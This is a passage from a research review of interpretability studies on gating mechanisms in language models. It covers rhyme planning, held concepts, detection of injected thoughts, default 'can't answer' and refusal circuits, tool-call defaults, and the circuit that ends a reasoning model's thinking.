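The queries worked as the output gate. When Traylor and colleagues changed only the register in the query, attention moved to the symbol stored in the other register, and the answer changed to match. No change to the query made the model attend to an ignored item.

This is about as clear a gate as anyone has found in a transformer. Patching the keys left the values untouched, so the symbol was still available at its position but no longer affected the answer. The keys are separate from the content, and the word "store" or "ignore" is an identifiable condition for release. But the condition was written in the input, and training rewarded the model for following it in every sequence. The experiment shows that attention can gate information, but not that a large language model gates the information that its task is done.

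Not every model learned the gate, either. Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more with different random starting weights. Five answered every test question correctly, and the other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%. Many of the imperfect models failed the patching tests, with scores as low as 49%, so they must have solved most of the task in some other way. Even a crude rule, answering "same" whenever the symbol has been stored in that register at any earlier point, is correct 80% of the time.

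### When training produces a gate

In an expanded paper with the same title, Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with attention learn the gates automatically. They simplified the task by giving each register its own set of symbols, so that a symbol alone identified its register. Models trained on this version learned the input gate but not the output gate. When the symbols to be ignored also had their own set, models could succeed by learning to disregard that set, and they learned neither gate.

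The gates also helped with unfamiliar material. Soni and colleagues withheld some pairings of symbols and registers during training, then tested the models on them. Models with both gates answered 99.7% of these questions correctly when 5% of the symbols had a missing pairing, and 95.3% when 60% did. Models trained on the two simplified tasks scored 77.2% and 88.6% on pairings they had not seen. Models that first learned the full task with two registers adapted to three within a few passes through the data, and reached higher accuracy than models that started with three.

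Soni and colleagues treat keys and queries as two gates, although attention always depends on both. They point out that memory in the brain has the same dependence, because a person cannot retrieve what never entered memory. Patching the keys makes an item unreachable, while patching the queries changes which reachable item the model uses.

If large models are similar, a gate on completion would develop only where training made it useful to track completion without acting on it. A job with several parts, unlike a single bug fix, might make this useful because the agent has to remember that one part is finished while it works on the next.

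### How a rhyme reaches the end of a line

Models trained on ordinary text also have to save some computed information for later use. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for this in Qwen-3, a family of open-weight models, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, networks that reproduce the output of an MLP layer from a few active features, which are easier to interpret than the layer's own activations.

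In the simplest task, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model writes "an", the article that fits "accountant", and features for "accountant" are active before the article appears. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and raising them to five times their normal level made "an" more likely in cases where a model had chosen "a". The model's representation of the coming word therefore affects the article before the word itself is written.

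Rhyming takes longer. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first lines of 985 couplets and had them write the second lines. The largest of the five models produced an exact rhyme in about 60% of cases, and in about 80% if a matching vowel counts. One of its couplets begins "Fury burns where calm once stayed" and continues "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Hanna and Ameisen traced how the model arrived at "laid":

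1. At "stayed", features that mark the end of a line of poetry become active, along with features for the sound "-ayed".
2. The model begins the second line with little sign of planning its last word.
3. About halfway through the second line, features that mark the approach of a line's end become active.
4. These near-end features direct attention back to "stayed", where the end-of-line features attract it, and attention heads copy the rhyme sound into the second line.
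5. The rhyme features stay active until the model writes "laid".
6. End-of-line features become active again, and the model ends the line.

The model usually represents a sound in advance, not a particular word. In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific word before it appeared, such as "night" ahead of the phrase "in the night". They contrast this with an earlier study in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the word "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line that led up to it.

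They then changed the features to see which ones mattered. For most of these tests they used couplets that the model had originally rhymed.

| Features changed | Where | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-end | From early in the second line | Raised to 5 times normal | Rhyme appears more than two tokens early |
| Near-end | Throughout the second line | Set to −5 times normal | Fewer than 20% of lines rhyme |
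| End-of-line | End of the first line | Set to −5 times normal | Fewer than 20% of lines rhyme |
| End-of-line | From early in the second line | Raised to 5 times normal | Line ends early |
| End-of-line | After the second line's rhyme | Set to −5 times normal | Line goes on without ending |
| Rhyme | End of the first line | Original set to −3 times normal, another rhyme raised to 7 times | New rhyme in about 40% of lines |

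*The rhyming results in the first three rows are for models larger than 0.6 billion parameters, and the last row is for the larger models.*

The end-of-line features resemble a very small-scale completion signal. They become active when a line is finished, and the model ends the line. When researchers reverse these features, the model keeps writing a line that is already complete. It continues because the completion signal has changed, not because a gate has closed.

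### Do the near-end features form a gate?

The near-end features are a better candidate for the gate. The model represents the rhyme sound from the end of the first line, but doesn't use it to choose a final word until these features are active. Changing the near-end features changes when a rhyme appears, and its sound can be changed through the rhyme features. The choice of sound therefore seems to be separate from its release, which depends on the line nearing its end.

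The route also resembles the one in Traylor and colleagues' model. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the end-of-line features work through the keys, by marking where the rhyme is, and that the near-end features work through the queries, by starting the search for it. To test this, they found the five attention heads whose attention to the first line fell most when they suppressed the near-end features, then redirected only those heads away from that line. Rhyming fell far below its original 100% but stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they suppressed the features themselves, so some of the effect must take another route.

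The evidence for calling this a gate has two weaknesses. Setting a feature to −5 times its normal level not only removes it but also pushes the activations in the opposite direction. Raising the near-end features often produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray", which could mean that these features release the rhyme repeatedly or just that they make rhyming words more likely. Researchers could test these explanations by changing the rhyme and near-end features separately and together and measuring the margin of rhyming words.

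The planned rhyme also has some effect before the end of the line. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the earlier words of the second line changed too, by more than random sampling would change them. But the altered words did not make the new rhyme more likely, since a model steered towards that rhyme was just as likely to produce it after the original wording.

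Silencing the near-end features prevents the rhyme instead of releasing it, so the mechanism is the opposite of disinhibition. These features retrieve unused information, and nothing in the circuit appears to have been suppressing it.

A probe may be able to predict a future word before the model has chosen it. In another experiment, Hanna and Ameisen asked models to add a sentence that introduces a new animal to a story. In the open-weight model Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted fairly well which of four common animals would appear. They then replaced all of that token's activations with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In each model they tested, the second animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The probe was probably detecting something about the story that made certain animals likely, rather than a choice the model had already made.

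### A concept in mind while copying a sentence

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) is mostly about whether Anthropic's Claude models can detect concepts that researchers insert into their activations. In one experiment, the prompt instead told the model to copy a sentence exactly while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. Unlike a rhyme, which eventually appears in the text, this concept should never appear there.

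To measure the concept, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when a user asked it to talk about aquariums and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words, which gave a direction that represents aquariums. Lindsey then calculated how closely the model's activations lined up with this direction as it copied the sentence.

Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most still represented it above the normal level when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as an instruction. Sentences that merely mentioned the word, such as by saying that there is or isn't such a thing, had much less effect or none.

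The difference between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. In Claude Opus 4.1, the concept returned to its normal level by the final layer, while in all the Claude 3 models it stayed above that level. Lindsey describes the concept as "silent" in the newer model and as a "motor impulse" in the older ones, as if the older models were closer to saying the word.

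*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change near the output. Its method estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later, on average across many texts. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model wrote only the numbers, its middle layers represented words such as "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done". In the last few layers, the method instead detected the next word of the output. "Done" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a model can represent its progress through a task without writing about it. However, this is one example, and the model stopped counting when it should have.

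### Why a concept might fade without a gate

Lindsey suggests that the concept fades in the last layers because a capable model predicts the next word of the sentence so strongly that this word overwhelms everything else. A mechanism that holds the concept back would also look like this, but Lindsey's explanation is simpler.

Lindsey's measure, cosine similarity, can fall even when nothing has suppressed the concept, because it depends on how large a share of the whole activation lies along the concept's direction. If the concept contributes 3 units and everything else contributes 4 units at right angles to it, the total length is 5 by Pythagoras' theorem, and the cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. If later layers then add information about the next word until everything else reaches 40 units, the total length is about 40.1 and the similarity falls to 0.07, although the concept still contributes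 3 units.

The fall in the concept's share does reduce its influence on the output, because models typically rescale the final activation to a standard size before turning it into scores for each word. But this is strong competition rather than gating, which would have to reduce the concept's 3 units or stop later layers from reading them.

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, repeated the copying task with 25 open-weight models, using ten concepts and 50 sentences. They measured the concept's contribution in absolute units, which would stay at 3 in the example. In 19 of the 25 models, the instruction had its strongest effect in the last 15% of the layers, so it is not a general feature of language models that the effect fades well before the output. The two studies used different models and different measures, so comparing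 them does not show whether Opus 4.1 suppresses the concept or dilutes it.

The concept sometimes seems to disturb the text as well. Kowalski and colleagues kept only trials in which the model copied the sentence almost perfectly. For Olmo 3 7B, this was 68% of trials in the main experiment. When they told the same model to think about the concept only at a particular layer, which no model could do, it copied correctly in 99% of trials. They suggest that an instruction may disturb the output less when the model cannot carry it out internally. Because the main results leave out the failed copies, they may overstate how well the concepts are separated from the output.

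### How much control do models have?

Kowalski and colleagues scored each model on six abilities. Most of the scores measure how far an instruction shifts the concept, in units of the concept's normal variation between sentences.

| Model | Raise the concept | Push it below normal | Place it in part of the sentence | Place it at one layer | Overall score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 4.82 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
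| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 3.44 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 2.32 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.74 | 0.28 | −0.22 | −0.01 | 0.06 |

Most models could easily raise a concept above its normal level, but nearly all had difficulty pushing it below that level. When models were told not to think about bread, the level of "bread" was mostly the same as with no instruction. A model can achieve this by not boosting the concept, so the result gives little support for an active suppression mechanism.

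Timing matters more for a gate, which should open at a particular moment. Models could concentrate a concept at the beginning, middle or end of a sentence, and did best at the end. They did much worse when Kowalski and colleagues asked for a precise boundary, such as thinking about bread only after the fourth word. The concept rose and fell too early in some models and too late in others. A near-end feature that shifts a rhyme by two tokens gives finer control than any of these instructions did.

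Holding a concept did not noticeably interfere with harder work. Gemma 3 27B was given algebra problems at five levels of difficulty and told to think about an unrelated word while solving them. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 11% as the problems got harder, but at each level it was the same with or without the instruction. The concept usually remained above its normal level in the activations, although the result was uncertain for the hardest problems. Information can evidently be present in the activations with little effect on the answer, as weak coupling also predicts.

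Another problem is that the concept's direction comes from prompts that ask the model to talk about bread, so it may partly measure bread's relevance to the user's request. A prompt that names bread and calls for attention to it would then raise the reading even if the model did nothing comparable to holding a thought. Lindsey explains the "think about" effect in similarly modest terms. Attention heads already carry words from the prompt to later positions, and the instruction may mark one word as more worth attending to.

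Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, removed the named concept. They told a model to raise or lower a score, calculated the score from its activations on a sentence, and showed it the result after each turn. They used 42 ways of calculating the score, most of them hard to guess from the text. Five models first wrote their own sentences, and Gemma 4 31B moved its score by 24 points on a scale of about 100. But a different model could move Gemma's score by a similar amount when it wrote the sentences instead. Good guesses about which sentences score well could therefore explain Gemma's result, even if Gemma had no access to its own activations.

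They then inserted the same sentence as the model's reply at every turn, so only its internal processing could change the score. Seven of ten models showed no control. For the other three, the score differed by at most 2 points between trying to raise it and trying to lower it.

These tests seem to measure different abilities. Two of the three models that succeeded, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, scored in the bottom five on Kowalski and colleagues' benchmark. Qwen 3.5 9B, which came third on that benchmark, showed no control in the test with fixed sentences. Raising a concept named in the prompt seems to depend mostly on following the instruction, and is weak evidence of whether a model can regulate its activations in general.

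### Is anything being held back?

The simplest explanation is that a language model predicts which word fits at each position, so it needs no gate to keep other words out of the text. "Laid" fits poorly after "Hope", and "aquariums" fits poorly when the task is to copy a sentence about something else. Both words can still be present in the activations because they are useful elsewhere or because attention carried them there.

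This account explains the copying experiments well. To explain the couplets, it also needs the near-end features, because what fits depends on where the line ends and these features supply that information. Once the account includes features that control when the model retrieves a rhyme, it differs from a gate mainly in what happens by default. A gate based on disinhibition would suppress the rhyme until the end of the line, whereas under the simpler account the model doesn't retrieve it before then.

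An experiment could test whether something suppresses the rhyme until the end of the line. Researchers could search for a component that makes rhyming words less likely in the middle of a line, then remove it without changing the near-end features. If something was suppressing the rhyme, the margin of rhyming words should rise while the margin of other equally unsuitable words stays the same. The same test would work for "aquariums".

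If an agent keeps working because nothing retrieves its completion signal when it chooses its next action, there is no suppressor to find by ablation. Researchers would have to follow Hanna and Ameisen's approach to the near-end features by finding what normally triggers the retrieval just before an agent stops and switching it on earlier, after the task is done.

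## Default answers that are released by suppression

Some circuits come closer to disinhibition than the rhyming circuit, where nothing seemed to hold the rhyme back. In these circuits, the model has a default answer, such as "I don't know" or "No", and gives a different one when something suppresses the default.

### Recognising a name

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one such circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". When the user asks about Michael Batkin, a name it does not know, it apologises and declines to answer. The circuit has four steps:

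1. Any conversation between a user and the assistant activates "can't answer" features, which push the reply towards an apology.
2. A personal name also activates features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model recognises the name, features for known entities become active and inhibit both groups.
4. Without the push towards an apology, the features that favour an answer determine the output.

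The default answer is specific to the assistant role. When the same model continues a text that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball".

The researchers tested the circuit by changing the features. Activating the known-answer features in the question about Batkin made the model say that he plays chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made the model sound unsure. But activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make it decline the Jordan question, and the changes that worked were much larger than the features' normal activity. The four steps are therefore only part of the explanation.

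The chess answer is good evidence that releasing an answer is separate from producing its content. Recognising a name lets an answer through but doesn't supply the content, which may be made up.

The same thing can happen without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that other people had written. When asked about a less well-known researcher, it said it could not name one. In the first case, the features for known entities were weakly active, probably because the model recognised the name, although it could not recall a paper. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the "can't answer" features more active, and the model declined to name a paper.

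This gate opens in response to familiarity, which usually accompanies having the answer but does not guarantee it. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* that the internal states of language models reflect how they recall knowledge and do not encode whether an answer is true. A gate that controls when an agent stops could fail in the same way if it responded to signs that usually accompany a finished task, such as a passing test.

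### Held back or outvoted?

Features that favour naming a sport are also active when the model is asked about Batkin, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them. By itself, this result shows a strong competing tendency, not a gate.

Some evidence suggests that the default also blocks the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues found directions in the activations that represent whether a model knows an entity. Steering along them made a model decline questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about ones it did not. The directions also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the final token, so part of the effect is to keep those facts from reaching it. They describe this part of their work as an initial exploration. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a similar effect in multiple-choice questions, where a feature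 that responds to a harmful request can keep attention from retrieving the correct answer, even though the model still represents it.

Comparing the scores of several possible answers could show how much the default works by raising the score of the apology and how much by stopping the model from retrieving facts about Jordan. Suppose that "basketball" leads "chess" by 4 logits when the default is suppressed. If the active default only raises the apology's score, that lead stays at 4. If it stops retrieval, the lead should shrink.

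A model can also give a default answer when it is able to give the correct one. An August 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a short case study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was told to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model said it didn't know, but it answered correctly when told to act as a graduate student. Playing a child strengthened features for "I don't know", and a feature for hard problems added to the effect. In the same role, the model still answered when asked for the square root of 25. The case study does not show whether the model had computed the square root of 27 while playing the child, so the default may not have held back a correct answer.

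Other models may instead answer by default. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) studied ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Components in the earlier layers built up a preference for answering, and components that favour abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse it. Just before the reply began, the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

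This looks like competition, except that the models still answered about as many unanswerable questions when Nguyen and colleagues amplified the abstaining components a thousandfold. If the abstaining signal had merely been too weak, amplifying it enough should have made the models abstain. Such extreme amplification may have disrupted the models in other ways. The researchers also classified the components by how their contributions differed between answerable and unanswerable questions, so an "abstaining" component does not necessarily push towards abstaining on every question.

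### Noticing an injected concept

The most detailed account of a default that something else suppresses comes from a task that tests whether models can detect injected thoughts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers added the direction for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Neither model reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

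Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the circuit that detects injected thoughts in Gemma3-27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers. They told the model that half of the trials would contain an injected thought, then added one of 500 concepts at layer 37. A second language model judged whether the reply claimed to detect something and named the right concept. Gemma detected about 39% of the injections and gave no false positives.

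Among the later MLP layers, replacing layer 45's output with its average from runs without an injection reduced detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. Layer 45 was also the only layer whose output clearly raised detection when copied from an injected run into a run without an injection.

They then used transcoders to divide the MLP outputs into features, and selected the 200 that pushed the reply most strongly towards "No". They call these gate features. Many of them are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger. This also happens when the concept's direction is reversed, so a graph of such a feature's activity against injection strength is shaped like an upside-down V.

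A single feature cannot easily compute this shape, because it responds to how far the activations have moved in one direction. It needs help from earlier features. For example, let one earlier feature equal the injection strength when it is positive and 0 otherwise, and let another do the same for negative strengths. If the gate equals 10 minus twice their sum, its activity is 10 with no injection and 4 at a strength of either +3 or −3. (The numbers are illustrative.)

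Macar and colleagues found features that suppress the gates and call them evidence carriers. They lie mostly in the layers just after the injection, and each becomes more active as the activations move in its preferred direction. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to general features of text, such as interjections. Different concepts activate different carriers, of which there are hundreds of thousands, but the carriers converge on a common set of gates. When the researchers ablated all the carriers for the most important gate in six example concepts, the gate's activity roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950, so the carriers had been suppressing it. Ablating only the top-ranked carriers reduced detection modestly, so the evidence is spread over many weak signals.

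### What the gate features do

An injection suppresses the gates. In one of their main tests, Macar and colleagues effectively closed the gates again by returning them to their higher level from runs without an injection. They describe this as ablating the gates, although they did not switch them off.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return gates to their level without an injection | Detection | 39.5% | 10.1% |
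| Copy the suppressed gates into runs without an injection | Reports of an injection | About 0% | Up to 25.1% |
| Return gates to their level without an injection | Naming the concept when the reply must begin "Yes" | 57.7% | 46.2% |

The first two rows show that suppressing the gates is necessary for most detections and sometimes enough to produce a report by itself. Some effect was likely, since the researchers chose these features because they push towards "No". But changing the 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "Yes" had almost no effect. The model seems to report an injection because the push towards "No" weakens, with little push towards "Yes".

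For example, if "No" has a logit of 5 and "Yes" has a logit of 3, and these are the only options, the model outputs "No" 88% of the time. If an injection lowers the logit of "No" to 1, the model outputs "Yes" 88% of the time, although the logit of "Yes" has not changed.

In the third row, the gates are closed and the model rarely reports an injection, but it can still name the concept in almost half of cases if the researchers write the start of its reply. Although this resembles an agent that has registered something but does not act on it, naming the concept does not show that the model registered the injection. Adding the direction for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, so the model can produce it without recognising that anything unusual has happened. Detection and naming also depend on largely different layers.

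No single gate explains much of the behaviour. The most important gate's activity correlated strongly with the strength of the injection (−0.85) but only weakly with whether the model detected the injection (−0.23).

### Where the default comes from

The base model, which was not trained as an assistant, lacks this circuit. Its upside-down V is much weaker, and no single MLP layer stands out. Gemma's base model reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one.

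Macar and colleagues traced the change in OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. After preference training, which teaches the model to favour one of two answers, it began to distinguish real injections from their absence. When the researchers repeated that stage with the preferences shuffled, the ability did not appear. Nobody had trained the model to detect injections, so the circuit probably developed for another purpose.

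The default is also easy to shift. Adding a single trained vector to the activations in every trial raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on concepts outside the training set, still with no false reports. The vector resembles the background level of dopamine because it is a constant input that makes release easier, but raising dopamine in the robot model eventually released unwanted actions too. A version of Gemma altered to refuse fewer requests behaved more like the robot model. At a lower injection strength, it detected 63.8% of injections, compared with 10.8% for the ordinary model, and false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. Its gates still showed the upside-down V, so they are not simply part of the mechanism for refusing requests.

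*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections but asks whether this involves any representation of their own states. They might only be detecting and reporting irregular activity. This distinction matters much less for gating than for claims about introspection, because in both cases something has to suppress the default "No". A more serious limit is that nearly all the work on the circuit used one model in a very artificial task.

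### Whether to report and what to report

A yes-or-no question cannot show whether a gate suppresses an answer or raises the alternative, since lowering "Yes" and raising "No" have the same effect on the choice. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a task with more options in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled words, or at none, and the model had to give the label or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right word in 44 to 66% of trials on average, for the concepts each had located best in earlier trials. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%.

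Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads. Thirty-two "gate heads" in the middle layers affect whether the model reports any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position it reports. The researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The model usually named the word from the router heads' run. When the researchers returned the gate heads to their state without an injection, the model often answered "none" even though the router heads supplied a position.

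A claim of gating needs this kind of joint test. The router heads carry the content, which here is the position, and it often fails to reach the output when other heads are in the wrong state. However, the gate heads could be acting only on the score for "none". If they control the content, closing them should also reduce the correct position's lead over the other nine.

The two studies reached different conclusions about where the gate is. Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head was critical and that ablating whole attention layers hardly affected detection. Zou and colleagues chose 32 heads across several layers for their combined effect, a method that would find a group of heads even if they can substitute for one another. The models and tasks also differed, so the two results may have different mechanisms.

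### Refusals that need a trigger

Some refusals of harmful or politically sensitive requests work the opposite way. In *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), an attention head in the middle layers responds to the sensitive part of a request, and later heads strengthen a signal towards refusal. On similar but harmless requests, the first head in one of the models attends to punctuation instead. Frank calls this head a gate, but it is inactive by default and starts a response when triggered, without anything having to be suppressed first.

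The first head contributes less than 1% of the direct push towards refusal in that model, so a search for the components with the largest effect on the output would miss it. A component that releases a stop action could be just as easy to miss.

Frank analysed three models in depth and only screened nine others for candidate heads. The later heads depended only partly on the first one, and changes inside the models did not reliably change their replies. Frank also cites four models in which a probe could identify politically sensitive requests with at least 93.8% accuracy, although the models' responses ranged from accurate answers to propaganda. All four contained the information that could trigger a refusal, but none of them usually refused.

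### Comparison with the basal ganglia

| Circuit | On by default | What suppresses the default | What is released | Do options compete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal ganglia | Inhibition of movement | Neurons in the striatum | A movement command | Yes, many actions |
| Known names | "Can't answer" features | Features for known entities | An answer | Yes, an apology and an answer |
| Injected concepts | Features that promote "No" | Evidence carriers | A report of an injection | Yes, "Yes" and "No" |
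| Refusals | No refusal signal | Nothing, since a trigger starts the response | A refusal | Not established |

A language model cannot pause as an animal can, so its default is itself an answer, such as an apology. Suppressing that answer lets the model output a different one.

The second step is less selective in language models. The striatum inhibits the output neurons for a particular action, but in language models the evidence carriers for many concepts act on the same gates, and recognising a name seems to permit any answer about it. Language models are closer in this respect to the rats with a silenced substantia nigra, which bit at anything that touched their whiskers. Claude similarly answered that Batkin plays chess because, without the default, the model gave whatever answer the question suggested.

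In the brain, the command already exists before it is released. The evidence that this also happens in language models is weaker. The model presumably has the answer about Jordan available before it replies, but no one has shown that the "Yes" in the yes-or-no task existed before the "No" weakened.

Competition between actions is also simpler in these models than in the basal ganglia, where a rival action adds to the inhibition on every other action and an action that has started becomes harder to displace. None of these studies found either effect. They examined a decision at the start of a single reply, whereas an agent has to decide at every step whether to act again.

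### A default of calling tools

The closest test on agents suggests that they act by default. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model begins its output with a tool call or with ordinary text. In many agent frameworks, a reply without a tool call stops the agent.

Qwen3-8B called a tool when a coding request contained the verb "write" and replied in text when "discuss" replaced that verb in the same request. The average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of request, at layer 24 on the last token of the prompt, gave a tool-call vector. Adding this vector to a "discuss" request produced a tool call, and subtracting it from a "write" request produced text.

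The tendency to call a tool came mostly from the scaffold's prompt. With neutral wording, the average probability of a call was 85%, and with a verb like "discuss" it was 0.4%. Removing the part of the prompt that shows how to format a call reduced the probability almost to zero, while keeping only that part raised it above 99% for both kinds of request. Empty messages and unrelated questions did not lead to calls, so the default applies only when there is a task.

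Verbs like "discuss" activate features that indicate a tool is unnecessary, and these features suppress the default of calling one. Verbs like "write" mostly don't affect the default. Removing the effect of only five of the suppressing features raised the rate of tool calls on "discuss" requests from 0 to 25.5%. The suppressing features had the larger influence in all seven models that Gong and colleagues tested.

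They then used the same vector in multi-step customer-service tasks, where the model had 16 to 43 tools and a history of at least 5,000 tokens. Subtracting the vector prevented 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it produced a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have written text. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions. The original vector therefore still affects whether the model calls a tool in the middle of a long run, although other influences sustained most of the calls when they subtracted it.

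An agent that continues after finishing its task may have a strong default tendency to continue that nothing has suppressed. To stop it, evidence of completion would have to activate the features for "tool unnecessary". Gong and colleagues did not test this, because they varied the request and the vector but not whether the task was done. Also, a text reply in a customer-service task may be a question to the user, so it does not necessarily show that the agent is trying to finish.

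When researchers track a completion probe after the code first becomes correct, they could also measure the activations' projection onto the tool-call vector. If the probe's output rose but the projection stayed the same, the completion signal would not be reaching the features that suppress the default. If the activations moved away from a tool call but the agent still made one, the cause would be in the later layers or in something else that promotes acting.

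## How reasoning models decide to stop thinking

In every reply, a reasoning model decides when to stop thinking, which is a smaller version of an agent's decision to end a task. The model writes out its thinking, which can run to thousands of tokens, then outputs a special end-of-thinking token and gives its answer or calls a tool. Like an agent's stop action, that token has to score higher than every other continuation. Models also tend to keep thinking after they could have answered. Researchers can study the decision to stop thinking more easily than the decision to end a task, because it is made with a single token and nothing outside the model changes while it thinks.

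### Answers that settle before the thinking ends

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used forced answering to find when a model's answer settles. After each sentence of the thinking, they cut off the rest, added the end-of-thinking token and the start of an answer, and let the model complete it. Suppose the forced answers to a multiple-choice question are B, B, C, B, D, D, D, D. The commitment point is the fifth sentence, where the model switches to D for good, and the three sentences after it don't change the answer.

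Datta and colleagues found that about half of the reasoning tokens across their models and tasks came after the last change of answer. On three harder benchmarks, the share was 32 to 67%. These figures seem to leave out questions on which the answer never changed. For example, Qwen3-4B's choice of tool never changed in 97.7% of cases. Including those cases would put its share close to 100%, but the reported share is 41.3%. The true share of reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged is therefore probably higher than half.

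*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) also found the gap in a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, by forcing an answer after every 2,048 tokens of thinking. On a set of hard problems, 54% of the thinking came after the commitment point, and on a broader set 64% did.

Researchers can identify the commitment point only in hindsight, because a settled answer looks the same at the time as one the model will later revise. When Lorup stopped the model as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points on the hard problems and 2.4 on the broader set. Some of the thinking after the commitment point is therefore reasonable checking that happens to change nothing. A settled answer can also be wrong, and in the runs that ended with a wrong answer, 59% of the thinking came after the model had settled on it.

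Some decisions settle late in a model's thinking. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through the thinking, a probe predicted the decision about as well as a classifier that read only the text (AUC 0.64 to 0.68, compared with 0.63). At the end of the thinking, the probe's AUC was 0.976.

### The termination circuit

In July 2026, a researcher described in a forum post what seems to trigger the end-of-thinking token. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on GSM8K, a school maths dataset. The researcher first used forced answering to find the point from which the answer stayed correct. This point is about halfway through the thinking in one passage of the post and around 30% through in another. Replacing the thinking with text from a different problem made the forced answers much less accurate, so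 the model needed its own reasoning to answer accurately.

A token's logit, or final score, is a sum of contributions from different parts of the network, so the researcher could measure how much each part contributed to the end-of-thinking token's logit when the model produced it. The MLP in layer 27 of 28 contributed about 40%. Eight components, mostly MLPs, contributed 71%, and attention heads very little. The researcher calls this small group of late MLPs, together with the layers that feed them, the termination circuit.

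The margin of the end-of-thinking token stayed far below zero for most of the thinking, even after the answer had settled. It then jumped in a single step when the model wrote its final answer sentence, such as "So the final answer is 723."

To test whether that sentence caused the jump, the researcher took it from the end of the thinking and inserted it earlier.

| Inserted sentence | End-of-thinking token became the most likely next token |
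|---|---|
| The model's own correct answer, after it had settled | 94% |
| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| The model's own correct answer, before it had settled | 16% |
| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| A random sentence that states no answer | 0% |

Ablating the circuit's four most important MLPs at the ends of sentences left the model unable to stop thinking, although its text stayed coherent. Copying the full internal state from the real stopping point to the end of an earlier sentence made the model stop there in about 99% of cases. The best single steering direction achieved only about 20% of that effect. Steering worked better just after the model had stated an answer, and strong enough steering could partly override a wrong number.

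### Is the circuit a gate?

The circuit appears to pass all four tests for a gate. Forced answering shows that the answer, which is the content being gated, is available before the model stops thinking. The margin stays far below zero after the commitment point, so a settled answer is not enough to end the thinking. The gate releases when the model states an answer that matches the settled one. The late MLPs also seem to be separate from the content, since ablating them prevents stopping without disrupting the reasoning.

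The MLPs start a process when a condition is met, like the near-end features that retrieve a rhyme. This is not disinhibition, because ablating the MLPs did not make the model stop thinking sooner.

Something in the model must be comparing the stated number with the settled answer, because the model stopped only 8% of the time when a sentence stated a different number after the answer had settled. If a settled answer and any answer statement each added to the stopping margin, they could produce some of the same results without a gate. Suppose the margin starts at −6 and each adds 4. Either one alone leaves the margin at −2, and both together raise it to +2. But the sum would also be +2 when the stated number is different, so the model would usually stop then too.

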